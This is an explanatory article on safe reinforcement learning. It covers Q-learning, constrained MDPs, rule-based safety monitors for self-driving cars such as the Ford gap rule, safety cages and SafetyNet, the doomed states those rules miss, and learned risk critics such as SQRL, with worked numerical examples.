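# Learned safety estimators beside rule-based safety monitors in reinforcement learning

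## Reinforcement learning and the rule-based safety monitor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers have used it for games, robots, power systems, healthcare and self-driving cars. Trial and error is far more dangerous on a motorway than in a board game, so engineers often put a rule-based safety monitor between the agent and the machine it controls. The monitor checks states or actions against hand-written rules and overrides the agent when a check fails. These rules cover only the dangers that engineers thought of, so researchers have added learned safety estimators, which are functions fitted to data that score how dangerous a state or an action is. An estimator can detect dangers that no rule covers, but it can also be wrong, and its errors are hard to find by inspection.

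### States, actions and values

The learning problem is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a highway simulation, a state might list the agent's speed and the distances and relative speeds of the cars around it, while the actions are manoeuvres such as braking or moving one lane to the left. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

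The agent is trained to maximise the discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of present and future rewards. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, but it also gives less weight to penalties for later accidents. With γ = 0.9 and one decision per second, a penalty ten seconds away counts for about 35% of its full value.

The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, this function satisfies the Bellman equation:

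Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Given these values, an agent does not need to plan ahead. It picks the action with the highest value in each state.

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates the function from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. After each step, the algorithm computes a learning target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and moves the old estimate towards it by a fraction called the learning rate. If the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 5 and γ = 0.9, the target is 5.5. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the estimate from 4 to 4.15.

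The target itself contains an estimate, so it is not obvious that repeating such updates leads anywhere. The reason it does is contraction: each full update shrinks the distance between any two value functions by a fixed factor below one. Take a single state with a single action that always earns a reward of 1, so that the update replaces a value V by 1 + 0.9V, and start from two different guesses:

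0 → 1 → 1.9 → 2.71 → …

20 → 19 → 18.1 → 17.29 → …

Each update multiplies the distance between the guesses by 0.9, so it falls from 20 to 18, then to 16.2 and 14.58. Both sequences approach 10, the only number that the update leaves unchanged. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) states the general result that the Bellman update is a contraction when distance is measured as the largest difference over all states and actions, and that the optimal Q-function is its only fixed point. Several safety methods change the learning target, and after each such change the update may no longer be a contraction.

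A table with one entry per state and action works for small problems, but not for a highway state made of 27 continuous measurements. Practitioners instead train a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the learning target. A replay buffer and a target network make training more stable. The replay buffer stores past steps and supplies random samples of them, because consecutive moments of driving are too similar to make good training data. The target network is a copy of the main network that changes only slowly or at intervals, and it computes the targets so that they do not shift with every update.

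These additions help in practice but do not restore the proof. Changing one network weight changes the values of many states at once, which never happens in a table. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the belief that convergence in tables carries over to neural networks as a common pitfall. Even for tables, sharp and complete results on how much data learning needs exist only for relatively basic settings, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026).

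### A limit on average cost and a limit at every step

A designer can express safety through the reward, by subtracting points for a crash, but then enough speed can outweigh some risk of crashing. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart by adding a separate cost and a ceiling on it. In the form that *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the problem is:

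maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

Here τ is a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one run), R(τ) and C(τ) are its total reward and total cost, and κ is the ceiling.

For some hazards, the designer wants to limit the total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use over a trip must stay below the charge in its battery, however that use is spread along the route. Such a limit does not suit collisions, because if a crash costs 1 and κ is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives a similar example of a chemical process with a maximum temperature. It describes the guarantee as only statistical, because the expected cost stays below the threshold over many runs but individual runs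 may overheat.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the problem of limiting average cost from a stricter one, in which the cost of every transition must stay at or below its limit. Its examples are collision avoidance and a robot that may release a glass only above a stable surface, since one bad release is irreversible even if the average cost is low.

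*FISAR* (2020) points out that a limit on each step can be written as a cumulative limit if every violation costs 1, every other step costs 0, and the costs are added without discounting over a run of fixed length. If the cumulative limit κ is zero, the expected number of violations must be zero, and therefore so must the probability of any violation. In practice, however, a learning algorithm estimates that expectation from samples, which may contain no violations even when the true violation rate is small but above zero.

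Zhao and colleagues also distinguish methods that become safe once training has converged from methods that keep the agent safe while it is still learning. The rule-based monitor is the simplest attempt to keep the agent safe during learning, since the monitor itself needs no training.

### The parts of a rule monitor

A monitor needs inputs, a check, a fallback action for when the check fails, and a choice of what signal the learner receives after an override. A highway-driving rule from the carmaker Ford has all four. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019) trained an agent on a simulated three-lane road with up to 30 other cars. The agent chose one of twelve combinations of a speed command and a lane command every second.

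The monitor's inputs are the gap to a nearby car and the closing speed, the rate at which that gap is shrinking. The check is:

gap − T_min × closing speed > d_min

with T_min = 3 seconds and d_min = 15 metres. In other words, if the closing speed stays the same for three seconds, more than 15 metres must remain. When the condition fails and the agent's car is faster than the one ahead, the monitor replaces the agent's speed command. The replacement depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed: hard brake at 2 seconds or less, brake between 2 and 3 seconds, maintain speed above 3 seconds. For a closing speed of 10 metres per second the rule works out as follows.

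| Gap | Gap − 3 × closing speed | Time to collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m | 5 s | Check passes; the agent's action stands |
| 40 m | 10 m | 4 s | Maintain speed |
| 25 m | −5 m | 2.5 s | Brake at 2 m/s² |
| 18 m | −12 m | 1.8 s | Hard brake at 4 m/s² |

As written, the rule replaces any speed command, so at a gap of 40 metres it would change even a decision to brake into "maintain". A monitor's fallback action can therefore reduce safety as well as improve it.

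Lane changes get further checks. The monitor forbids moving left from the leftmost lane or right from the rightmost. For any other change, it applies the gap condition to the car ahead and to the nearest cars in front and behind in the target lane. A change takes five seconds, and the monitor steers the car back if the condition fails at any point during it.

After an override, the learner in the Ford design trains on two records, kept in separate buffers. The rejected action goes into a collision buffer with the reward for a crash, and its learning target is that reward with no future value added. The replacement action, which the car executed, goes into the ordinary buffer with the state that followed, unless a crash followed. The rule supplies the label on the rejected action, since the car never executed that action and its outcome is unknown. If the rule wrongly scored a safe situation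 as unsafe, the agent still learns that the action was as bad as a collision.

Nageshrao and colleagues report that the agent converged after nearly 2,000 episodes with the check, but without it never learned a decent policy and always ended up colliding. They then let the trained agent keep learning from the overrides for 30,000 episodes. The number of overrides fell but never reached zero, which they attribute to errors in the neural network and possibly to the rigidity of the rules. So the monitor has to stay on after training. The simulated traffic was also less dangerous than real traffic in one respect, because no other car ever ran into the one ahead of it in its lane.

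### Safety cages and SafetyNet

Later designs used different fallbacks and training signals. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, used two rules, called safety cages, for a car following another in a single lane. One uses the time to collision, and the other uses the time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. Headway is needed because two cars travelling close together at equal speed have no finite time to collision but will probably crash if the leader brakes. Each cage sets a minimum amount of braking, which increases in steps as the time shortens. For headway, the minimum starts at 1.6 seconds and reaches full braking at 0.5 seconds. For time to collision, it starts at 2.5 seconds and reaches full braking at 1 second. The car applies the largest of the two minimums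 and the braking that the agent chose. A cage can therefore add braking but never reduce it, which avoids the oddity in the Ford rule.

Each breach also reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so the cages serve as a training signal as well as a guard. Over 5,000 training episodes, the agent without cages collided 30 times, while the agent with cages and the penalty never collided. The agent also reached its best level sooner with the penalty than with cages alone, although all the versions ended at the same reward.

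Kuutti and colleagues then switched the cages off and tested what the agents had learned, in 120 simulated drives totalling up to ten hours. With a full-sized network, training with cages made little difference, and neither agent collided. The agent trained with cages kept a longer minimum headway, 1.69 seconds against 1.53, but its smallest gap was shorter, 13.4 metres against 15.3. The team also tested a smaller network, for which they had deliberately chosen poor settings. It collided in all 120 drives when trained without cages and in none when trained with them. The cages therefore helped a weak learner in a simple task with one lane and one car ahead, but the result does not settle how much they would teach a stronger learner or one in heavier traffic.

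*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from Toyota's Woven Planet division that used a rule-based monitor on public roads. A neural network learned to plan the car's path by imitating 300 hours of human driving. This is imitation learning, without rewards, but the monitor has the same structure as those above. It receives the planned trajectory, the map, the traffic lights and the predicted movements of other road users. It checks whether the car can physically follow the plan, whether the plan breaks a traffic rule, such as the requirement to stop at a red light, and whether it would make the car hit or come too close to anything else. If a check fails, the system generates alternative trajectories that keep speed, keep distance or make an emergency stop, discards those that fail the same checks, and executes the one closest to the rejected plan.

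In simulation, the fallback layer cut collisions, counted as any approach within 5 centimetres, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Harsh braking fell by 92%. But the car also became more cautious, and episodes in which it lagged well behind the human driver's recorded progress rose by 29.5%. With the layer on, even planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving had collision rates near zero, which suggests that the rules accounted for most of the safety.

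Vitelli and colleagues also drove the system for more than 150 miles through San Francisco, with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The collision rate in simulation implies fewer than one collision over that distance, so the road test shows that the combination works in real traffic but was too short to confirm how safe it is. In one simulated failure, the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The rules set no limit on how close the car could come to a lane boundary, and they did not fully allow for errors in predictions about other vehicles.

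### What followed, and why engineers keep rules

The Ford group worried that rules like its gap rule might be too conservative and cover only the situations their designers had considered. In *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues (2022) used control barrier functions instead. These score how far the system is from the edge of a safe region and rule out any control input that would lower that score too quickly. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, ran a learned controller and a safety controller in parallel for a car turning left across oncoming traffic. A rule-based switch selects between them, and the learner receives a penalty whenever the safety controller takes over.

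Switching between two unlike controllers can make a car jerk. To reduce this, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use a safe-distance rule to select which of up to eleven Q-networks should act, so that control passes from one learned network to another. A run-time component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions is generally called a shield, and some shields come from a formal model of the environment instead of a person's list of rules.

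Written rules have remained in use through all these changes, mostly because people can read them. Aksjonov and Kyrki credit this readability for the dominance of rules in safety-critical systems. The graded response in the Ford rule depends on four thresholds. The network it monitors has 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 12 outputs, or about 14,000 adjustable numbers, none of which means anything on its own. A tester can run the gap rule through every combination of gap and closing speed on a fine grid and compare each response with the intended one. After an accident, an investigator can put the logged gap and speed into the inequality and establish whether the monitor should have acted. Kuutti and colleagues likewise argue that traditional validation and verification methods work on a fully interpretable supervisor but not on an opaque network.

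It is also very difficult to write down everything a good driver weighs up, from comfort to progress. Vitelli and colleagues found it far easier to specify a few hard constraints, such as avoiding obstacles and staying within the car's physical limits. A monitor only has to detect unacceptable plans, and the learned part can handle the finer trade-offs.

Aksjonov and Kyrki themselves warn that universal hand-written rules, though readable, are extremely hard to design and prone to hidden errors. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, kept the gap rule but argued that it might not prevent every collision, because other drivers' behavior varies so much, and might sometimes restrict the car needlessly. They added a learned model that predicts several steps ahead. A check of the current gap makes no such prediction,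 so a car may pass it even when no available sequence of actions can avoid a crash.

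## Which unsafe states a hand-written rule misses

Researchers divide the states of a system into three groups. In a failure state, the harm has already happened, such as when a car has hit something or a robot has fallen to the floor. In a doomed state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but no available sequence of actions avoids a failure. All other states form the safe set, from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb, which is doomed because it will hit the kerb even under maximum braking. A car one kilometre from the kerb still has many ways to stay safe.

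For a system without randomness, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define the safe set as:

safe set = { x : some controller u keeps φ(x, u, t) outside F at all times t }

Here F is the set of failure states, and φ(x, u, t) is the state the system reaches at time t if it starts in x and follows u. The doomed states are those outside both F and the safe set. Control theorists call the safe set the viability kernel. A system can stay inside it indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. Massiani and colleagues point out that avoiding failure states one step at a time is therefore not enough, because the controller may reach a state in which every action eventually leads to failure.

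Papers differ in what they call "safe". *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls doomed states "irrecoverable". In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call every state outside F safe, even when a robot has stumbled and can no longer recover but has not yet hit the ground. A claim that a monitor keeps an agent in safe states therefore may not mean that the agent avoids doomed states.

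Randomness makes it harder to separate safe states from unsafe ones, because a state may carry a risk of failure that no policy can remove, even though failure isn't certain. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) includes a state in the safe set only if failure can be avoided with probability one. Eisele and colleagues require a probability of at least 1 − δ over a limited number of steps, because unbounded noise makes any guarantee over an endless run impossible. A state with an unavoidable failure risk of 0.5% is in their set if δ = 0.01 but not if δ = 0.001.

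### A rule that passes a doomed state

A gap rule like the one in the Ford highway system, but with T_min = 2 seconds and d_min = 5 metres, can miss an unsafe state. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 70 metres ahead. The rule computes 70 − 2 × 30 = 10 metres, which is more than 5, so the check passes. But at a braking rate of 6 m/s², the car needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the car cannot brake harder or steer away, it will hit the obstacle at almost 8 metres per second.

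The rule correctly flags failure states, since a state fails the check whenever the gap is zero and the car is still closing. It misses this doomed state because its threshold grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. Above about 26 metres per second (95 km/h), the braking distance is longer than the threshold.

| Closing speed | Gap at which the rule triggers | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Difference |
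|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 8 m | 17 m early |
| 20 m/s | 45 m | 33 m | 12 m early |
| 30 m/s | 65 m | 75 m | 10 m late |
| 35 m/s | 75 m | 102 m | 27 m late |

If T_min were raised to 2.4 seconds, the rule would trigger in time at 30 metres per second but not at 35. It would also trigger even earlier at low speeds, where it is already too cautious.

Whether a state is doomed also depends on how hard the car can brake. Stopping from 30 metres per second within 70 metres takes 6.4 m/s² of braking. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades traffic situations by the braking they require. For a car following another vehicle, it classes 4.03 to 7.06 m/s² as high-risk and anything higher as infeasible. By that standard, the car in the example is at high risk but can still avoid a crash.

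A monitor has to act before the car enters a doomed state, because no fallback action can help afterwards. Suppose the agent makes one decision per second. At a gap of 100 metres the car is still in the safe set, but if it keeps its speed for another second, the gap will be 70 metres and the car will be doomed. At 100 metres, the monitor therefore has to block the agent from keeping its speed, even though the gap is still 35 metres above the gap rule's minimum.

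### Rules that react too late

In the braking example, the rule covers the right hazard and has accurate measurements, so a better formula would fix it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, uses such formulas. Its safe distances account for vehicle speeds, response times and maximum braking, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains.

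A neighbouring car that cuts in is harder to handle, because the danger depends on another driver's next move. Suppose a rule checks only the gap in the agent's own lane, and that lane is empty. In the next lane, a car 15 metres ahead and travelling 15 metres per second more slowly starts to move across. The check passes until that car enters the lane. By then the agent's car needs a gap of almost 19 metres to slow to the other car's speed at 6 m/s², and it has at most 15.

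*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested two rule-based driver models on real cut-ins. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses these models as benchmarks of a "competent and careful" driver. The study reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a US study of everyday driving, removed the human driver's evasive action, and let each model respond instead. One model begins to react when the neighbouring car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. It generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three of the 38 cases. The sample favoured the humans because it contained only events in which they had avoided a crash. The three crashes are therefore evidence that the rule can brake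 too late, but they do not measure its crash rate in ordinary traffic.

A learned estimator needs recorded driving sequences to warn earlier, with inputs such as the neighbouring car's sideways position and speed. The labels can come from the rule. In the two-module highway system of Baheri and colleagues, a network predicts future states and the gap rule checks each prediction. In the braking example, an accurate prediction one second ahead would raise the alarm at 95 metres instead of 65, leaving enough room to stop.

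An estimator that flags a state only when it predicts an actual collision has to look further ahead. A car that starts braking fully 70 metres from an obstacle hits it only after 3.7 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that every state from which failure is unavoidable leads to failure within some fixed number of steps. If so, a perfect predictor that looks at least that far ahead can recognise all such states.

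### Hazards that the rule never names

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US federal investigators reported that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. This gap was in the driving system as a whole, but a separate monitor's rules can have the same gap. Changing the threshold of a rule about cars ahead does not make it apply to people crossing the road.

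A rule can also cover the right hazard but define it in terms that work only in some places. RSS defines safe distances along and across a lane. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* considers this insufficient at intersections and roundabouts, where the check must account for the paths that other vehicles follow.

To detect hazards that no rule covers, an estimator needs labels that record harm regardless of its cause. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) used such labels in *Learning to be Safe* for a simulated four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand. The labels marked whether each state was a failure, such as a fall or a dropped object. They argue that such failures are easy to recognise, but that it is hard to list in advance all the conditions that lead to them. With enough examples, an estimator can learn those conditions from the states and actions that preceded failures.

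### Wrong or missing observations

Even a correct formula fails if its inputs are wrong. A rule that required the full 75 metres of braking distance would still classify the car in the example as safe if a sensor reported the 70-metre gap as 80. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that RSS cannot guarantee that a car will follow its rule against hitting anyone from behind if the perception system fails to detect the vehicle ahead. Snow and rain also lengthen braking distances. If ice limits braking to 3 m/s², the car in the example needs 150 metres to stop, so a rule that does not measure road grip will be wrong on ice even if it is right on a dry road.

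The Uber car had radar, lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and a camera, but WNYC reports that the system could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and did not predict her path correctly. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. One accident can involve an unnamed hazard, a faulty observation and a late reaction.

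An estimator can correct such errors only if it has information the rule lacks, such as raw sensor data, a measurement of wheel slip or a history of earlier readings. Its training data must pair that information with the true state or with what happened afterwards. If dry and icy roads produce identical inputs, the estimator cannot tell them apart, however much data it is trained on, and its best estimate is an average of the two risks.

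Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warn in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that safety checks that depend on trained systems may fail without warning when conditions differ from those in training. This applies equally to a learned estimator and to a hand-written rule that gets its distances from a neural network.

### Rules that block safe behaviour

The example rule also flags some safe states. At 10 metres per second, it triggers 25 metres from an obstacle, although the car could stop in about 8 metres. Some extra distance is useful because drivers and sensors react with a delay, but the rule also interferes with a car that is about to stop normally.

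The second driver model that Olleja and colleagues tested braked substantially earlier than the human drivers, and they suspect it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. RSS has a similar bias. According to *ScenePilot* (2026), the RSS distance formulas are intentionally conservative, so they would flag many near-crashes that the car could still physically avoid.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard with five hand-written driving rules. Checking a fixed box in front of the car would cause needless braking for parked cars at the kerb and oncoming traffic on bends, so the guard checks only the path the car plans to follow. Rule-based monitors for software agents also produce false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

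False alarms can lead engineers to weaken a safety system. Uber's engineers had added "action suppression", which held back planned braking for one second to prevent unnecessary hard braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that it took effect just before the car hit Herzberg, when braking could still have reduced the force of the impact.

Training an estimator to reduce false alarms requires data on what would have happened without the override. The monitor's logs do not contain this, because the fallback action replaced the one the agent chose. Engineers can obtain the missing outcomes from simulations that replay the situation with the monitor switched off, or from recordings of human drivers who passed through similar states without harm.

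### What an estimator inherits from its labels

Suppose a training set contains a thousand drives in which a car skids off a bend on an empty road. There is no vehicle ahead, so the gap rule labels every state safe, including the last. An estimator trained on these labels would learn to treat the drives as safe, and more data of the same kind would only make it more confident. An impact sensor would label every drive a failure. An estimator trained on the sensor's labels could learn which combinations of speed and curvature come before a skid, without anyone writing a rule about bends.

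An estimator that takes its labels from a rule can learn which states lead to a violation of that rule, so it can flag them before the violation occurs. Its main limit is that it cannot detect a hazard that never triggers the rule, except by accident when the hazard resembles one that does. It also inherits the rule's false alarms.

*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) contains a formal version of this limit. The designer specifies the failure states in advance, and these, together with the system's dynamics, determine exactly which other states are safe and which are doomed to fail. If the designer leaves skids out of the failure set, the calculation also misses every state that is doomed only because it leads to a skid.

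Labels from observed failures are also limited, because someone must decide which outcomes count as failures. A sensor that detects falls, for example, will not record that the robot has burned someone's hand. But there are usually far fewer kinds of harmful outcome than causes of them, so these labels can reveal hazards that a rule's author did not foresee.

Learning from failures also requires that failures occur. Srinivasan and colleagues first train in a setting that can tolerate them, and suggest simulation, slow movement, human supervision or existing accident records as possible sources. Rule labels require no accidents and are available for every state, so a designer may reasonably use them alongside observed failures.

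### Can engineers list every failure?

Amodei and colleagues accept that hand-written overrides often work. For example, a robot helicopter can be programmed to spin its propellers and gain altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. They argue that such overrides work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. A system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in very many ways, and they think it unlikely that anyone could write a rule against each one.

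For narrow systems with a good mathematical model, engineers do not have to list the doomed states by hand. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys a method that computes them. Given the failure states, the equations of motion and a bound on disturbances such as wind, the method finds every state from which those disturbances could force the system into failure, whatever control actions it takes. For the helicopter, this would replace a fixed minimum altitude with one that depends on how fast it is descending.

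The computation required by the standard grid method grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a braking problem with only gap and closing speed has 10,000 states to check. Six variables give 10¹² states, and the 20 measurements in the highway state that Baheri and colleagues use would give 10⁴⁰. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have applied the method in practice to at most six variables. They also note that planning for the worst possible disturbance can make the result overly conservative.

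One general rule can also cover many causes of unsafe states. The collision rule in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving* applies to any obstacle on the planned path, including animals and debris, so there is no need to list each object. Loss of tyre grip still needs a separate rule.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether engineers can list every failure and accurately model what leads to each one. A narrow task does not guarantee that they can do either. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses its benchmark models in only three kinds of traffic conflict. In one of these, Olleja and colleagues found that one model braked too late and the other too early.

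Learning from observed failures instead of writing rules by hand is also difficult for a power grid, because operators cannot cause large numbers of blackouts to collect training data. Simulated blackouts can provide some of this data, but a simulator reproduces only the mechanisms its designers built into it.

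## Learned estimates of the probability of failure

The simplest learned safety estimator is a classifier trained on labelled examples to sort states into safe and unsafe. The labels come from outside the classifier, for example from a rule, a crash sensor or a record of what happened next, and they stay the same throughout training. A risk critic estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. Like Q-learning, it learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training target includes its own current estimate for the next state, so the target changes as the critic improves.

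### A classifier in place of hand-written rules

*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) replaces a rule monitor with a classifier in a toy game called Crossroad. The agent must cross a road on which seven cars move left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the other side and −1 for a collision, which ends the game. The program describes each state in symbols, such as "a car is close" and "that car is directly to the north". A hand-written rule forbids moving up when both are true.

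The agent used Q-learning with a table of values. It sometimes took random actions to explore, and the rules removed unsafe actions from the random draw. In a stricter version, the rules also overrode actions the agent chose from its learned values.

For the learned version, the team trained a logistic regression on symbolic states labelled safe or unsafe. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Before the agent took an exploratory action, a model of the game computed the next state, and the classifier classified that state as safe or unsafe. The agent's rewards rose along almost the same curve as with the hand-written rules.

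This shows that a very simple estimator can replace a rule in a small game, but the evidence is limited to matching reward curves, which can look alike even if the classifier and the rules disagree about some states. The check also needs a model that predicts the next state, and such a model is often unavailable in a real environment.

Checking the next state also comes too late to avoid some dangers. Nikonova and colleagues found that their hand-written rules reduced deaths in four Atari games but did not eliminate them. They suspect that the reduction was smaller in games such as Ms. Pac-Man because the agent must plan several steps ahead to avoid states where death is inevitable. A classifier trained only to recognise collisions would miss those states too.

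### The risk critic's equation

A risk critic gives a high score to actions that lead to failure many steps later. Suppose a run ends at the first failure, and let T be the number of steps until then. The critic's score is the expected value of γᵀ, where γ is a discount factor and γᵀ counts as 0 if no failure occurs. With γ = 1, the score is the probability that the agent will fail at some point.

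If s is already a failure state, then T = 0 and the score is 1. Otherwise, the agent takes action a, reaches some state s′ and chooses its next action a′. Seen from s′, the failure is one step closer, so the score of a in s is γ times the expected score of a′ in s′. One equation covers both cases:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

The factor 1 − I(s) removes the future term once a failure has happened. Without it, a failure could count more than once and the score could exceed 1. The next action a′ comes from the agent's policy, whereas the Bellman equation for rewards takes a maximum over actions.

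Srinivasan and colleagues train a neural network to match the right-hand side, using a target network to compute Q(s′, a′).

Suppose all scores start at zero, γ = 0.9, and a robot passes through states A, B and C and then falls. Updates raise the score of the fallen state to 1, then that of C to 0.9, B to 0.81 and A to 0.73. Nobody has to label A, B or C as dangerous. The critic can also combine separate recordings. If the robot went from A to B in one run and from B to a fall in another, the score of A still rises. Errors spread in the same way, so if the critic overrates the danger of B, it will soon overrate A as well.

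### How discounting shortens the warning

Discounting makes a distant failure score lower than a near one, even when both are certain:

| Steps until certain failure | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

With γ = 0.9, an action that is certain to lead to failure ten steps later scores 0.35. A shield that blocks actions scoring above 0.4 allows it, and doesn't block the agent's actions until the failure is eight steps away, when the score reaches 0.43. An action with a 39% chance of causing failure at the next step also scores 0.35, so the score alone cannot distinguish a certain but distant failure from a possible immediate one.

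Late warnings do no harm if the agent can still escape. In the braking example, however, a car that starts braking at full force 70 metres from an obstacle still hits it 3.7 seconds later. If the agent makes ten decisions per second, the collision is 37 steps away, so with γ = 0.9 the state scores only 0.02 even though the collision is unavoidable. Raising the score above 0.4 would require a γ of about 0.976.

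Published settings often give much shorter warnings. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues use γ = 0.7 and block actions that score above 0.1, so an action that leads to certain failure is blocked only if the failure is at most six steps away.

Raising γ too far can make it hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted the scores of risk critics in simple navigation tasks. As they raised γ, the scores began to rise further from the obstacles, which gives an earlier warning. When they raised it too far, high scores spread across the whole space. One likely reason is that a policy with a small chance of failure at every step will almost certainly fail if it runs for long enough, so without discounting, nearly every state would score close to 1.

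### The same action under different policies

The score also depends on what the agent does after the action. In the braking example, a car 100 metres from the obstacle can still stop in time. If its policy is to brake, the risk is zero. If its policy is to keep going, a crash is certain. Both answers are correct, each for its own policy. (The safety value avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can.)

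This causes trouble when the training data come from several policies. Suppose a cautious action leads to a state that appears 100 times in the recordings. A random policy from early in training controlled 50 of these cases and failed in 60% of them. The current careful policy controlled the other 50 and failed in 2%. If the learning targets use the recorded next actions, the critic learns an average risk of about 31%, ignoring discounting. A shield with a 10% threshold would then block the cautious action, although its risk under the current policy is only 2%.

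Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from reckless policies can make a critic overestimate the probability of failure. But they can't leave this data out, because the critic also needs examples of failure.

Another option is to compute the target using a next action drawn from the current policy instead of the recorded one. This removes the influence of the old policy's choices, but the current policy may choose actions that rarely appear in the data, and the critic's scores for those are little more than guesses. Three methods from 2020 deal with these difficulties in different ways.

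### Learning about failure before the real task

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), pre-trains a risk critic on an easier task where failures are tolerable. The agent then uses this critic to learn a harder task with fewer failures.

Pre-training alternates between free exploration and episodes filtered by the critic. During exploration, the agent trains its task policy with an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour, so that it meets many kinds of failure. It then runs a few episodes with the critic's filter switched on, and the critic trains on these recent episodes. Because this data comes from a filtered policy, training on it reduces the pessimism described above. During the filtered episodes, the agent prefers actions that score just below the threshold, because the critic learns most from cases near the boundary between safe and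 unsafe.

The filter, called an action mask, gives zero probability to every action whose risk score is above the threshold and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three actions, their risk scores are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.08, and the threshold is 0.1. The mask removes the first action and raises the probabilities of the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

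Robots usually have infinitely many possible actions, so the agent samples a limited set and discards the risky ones. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these actions usually steadied the robot but earned little reward for the rest of the episode.

In the new task, the mask checks every action while the task policy continues to learn. A penalty on predicted risk also trains the policy to propose fewer actions that the mask would reject. The designers have to choose the threshold and the discount factor during pre-training, because testing bad values on the real task would be dangerous.

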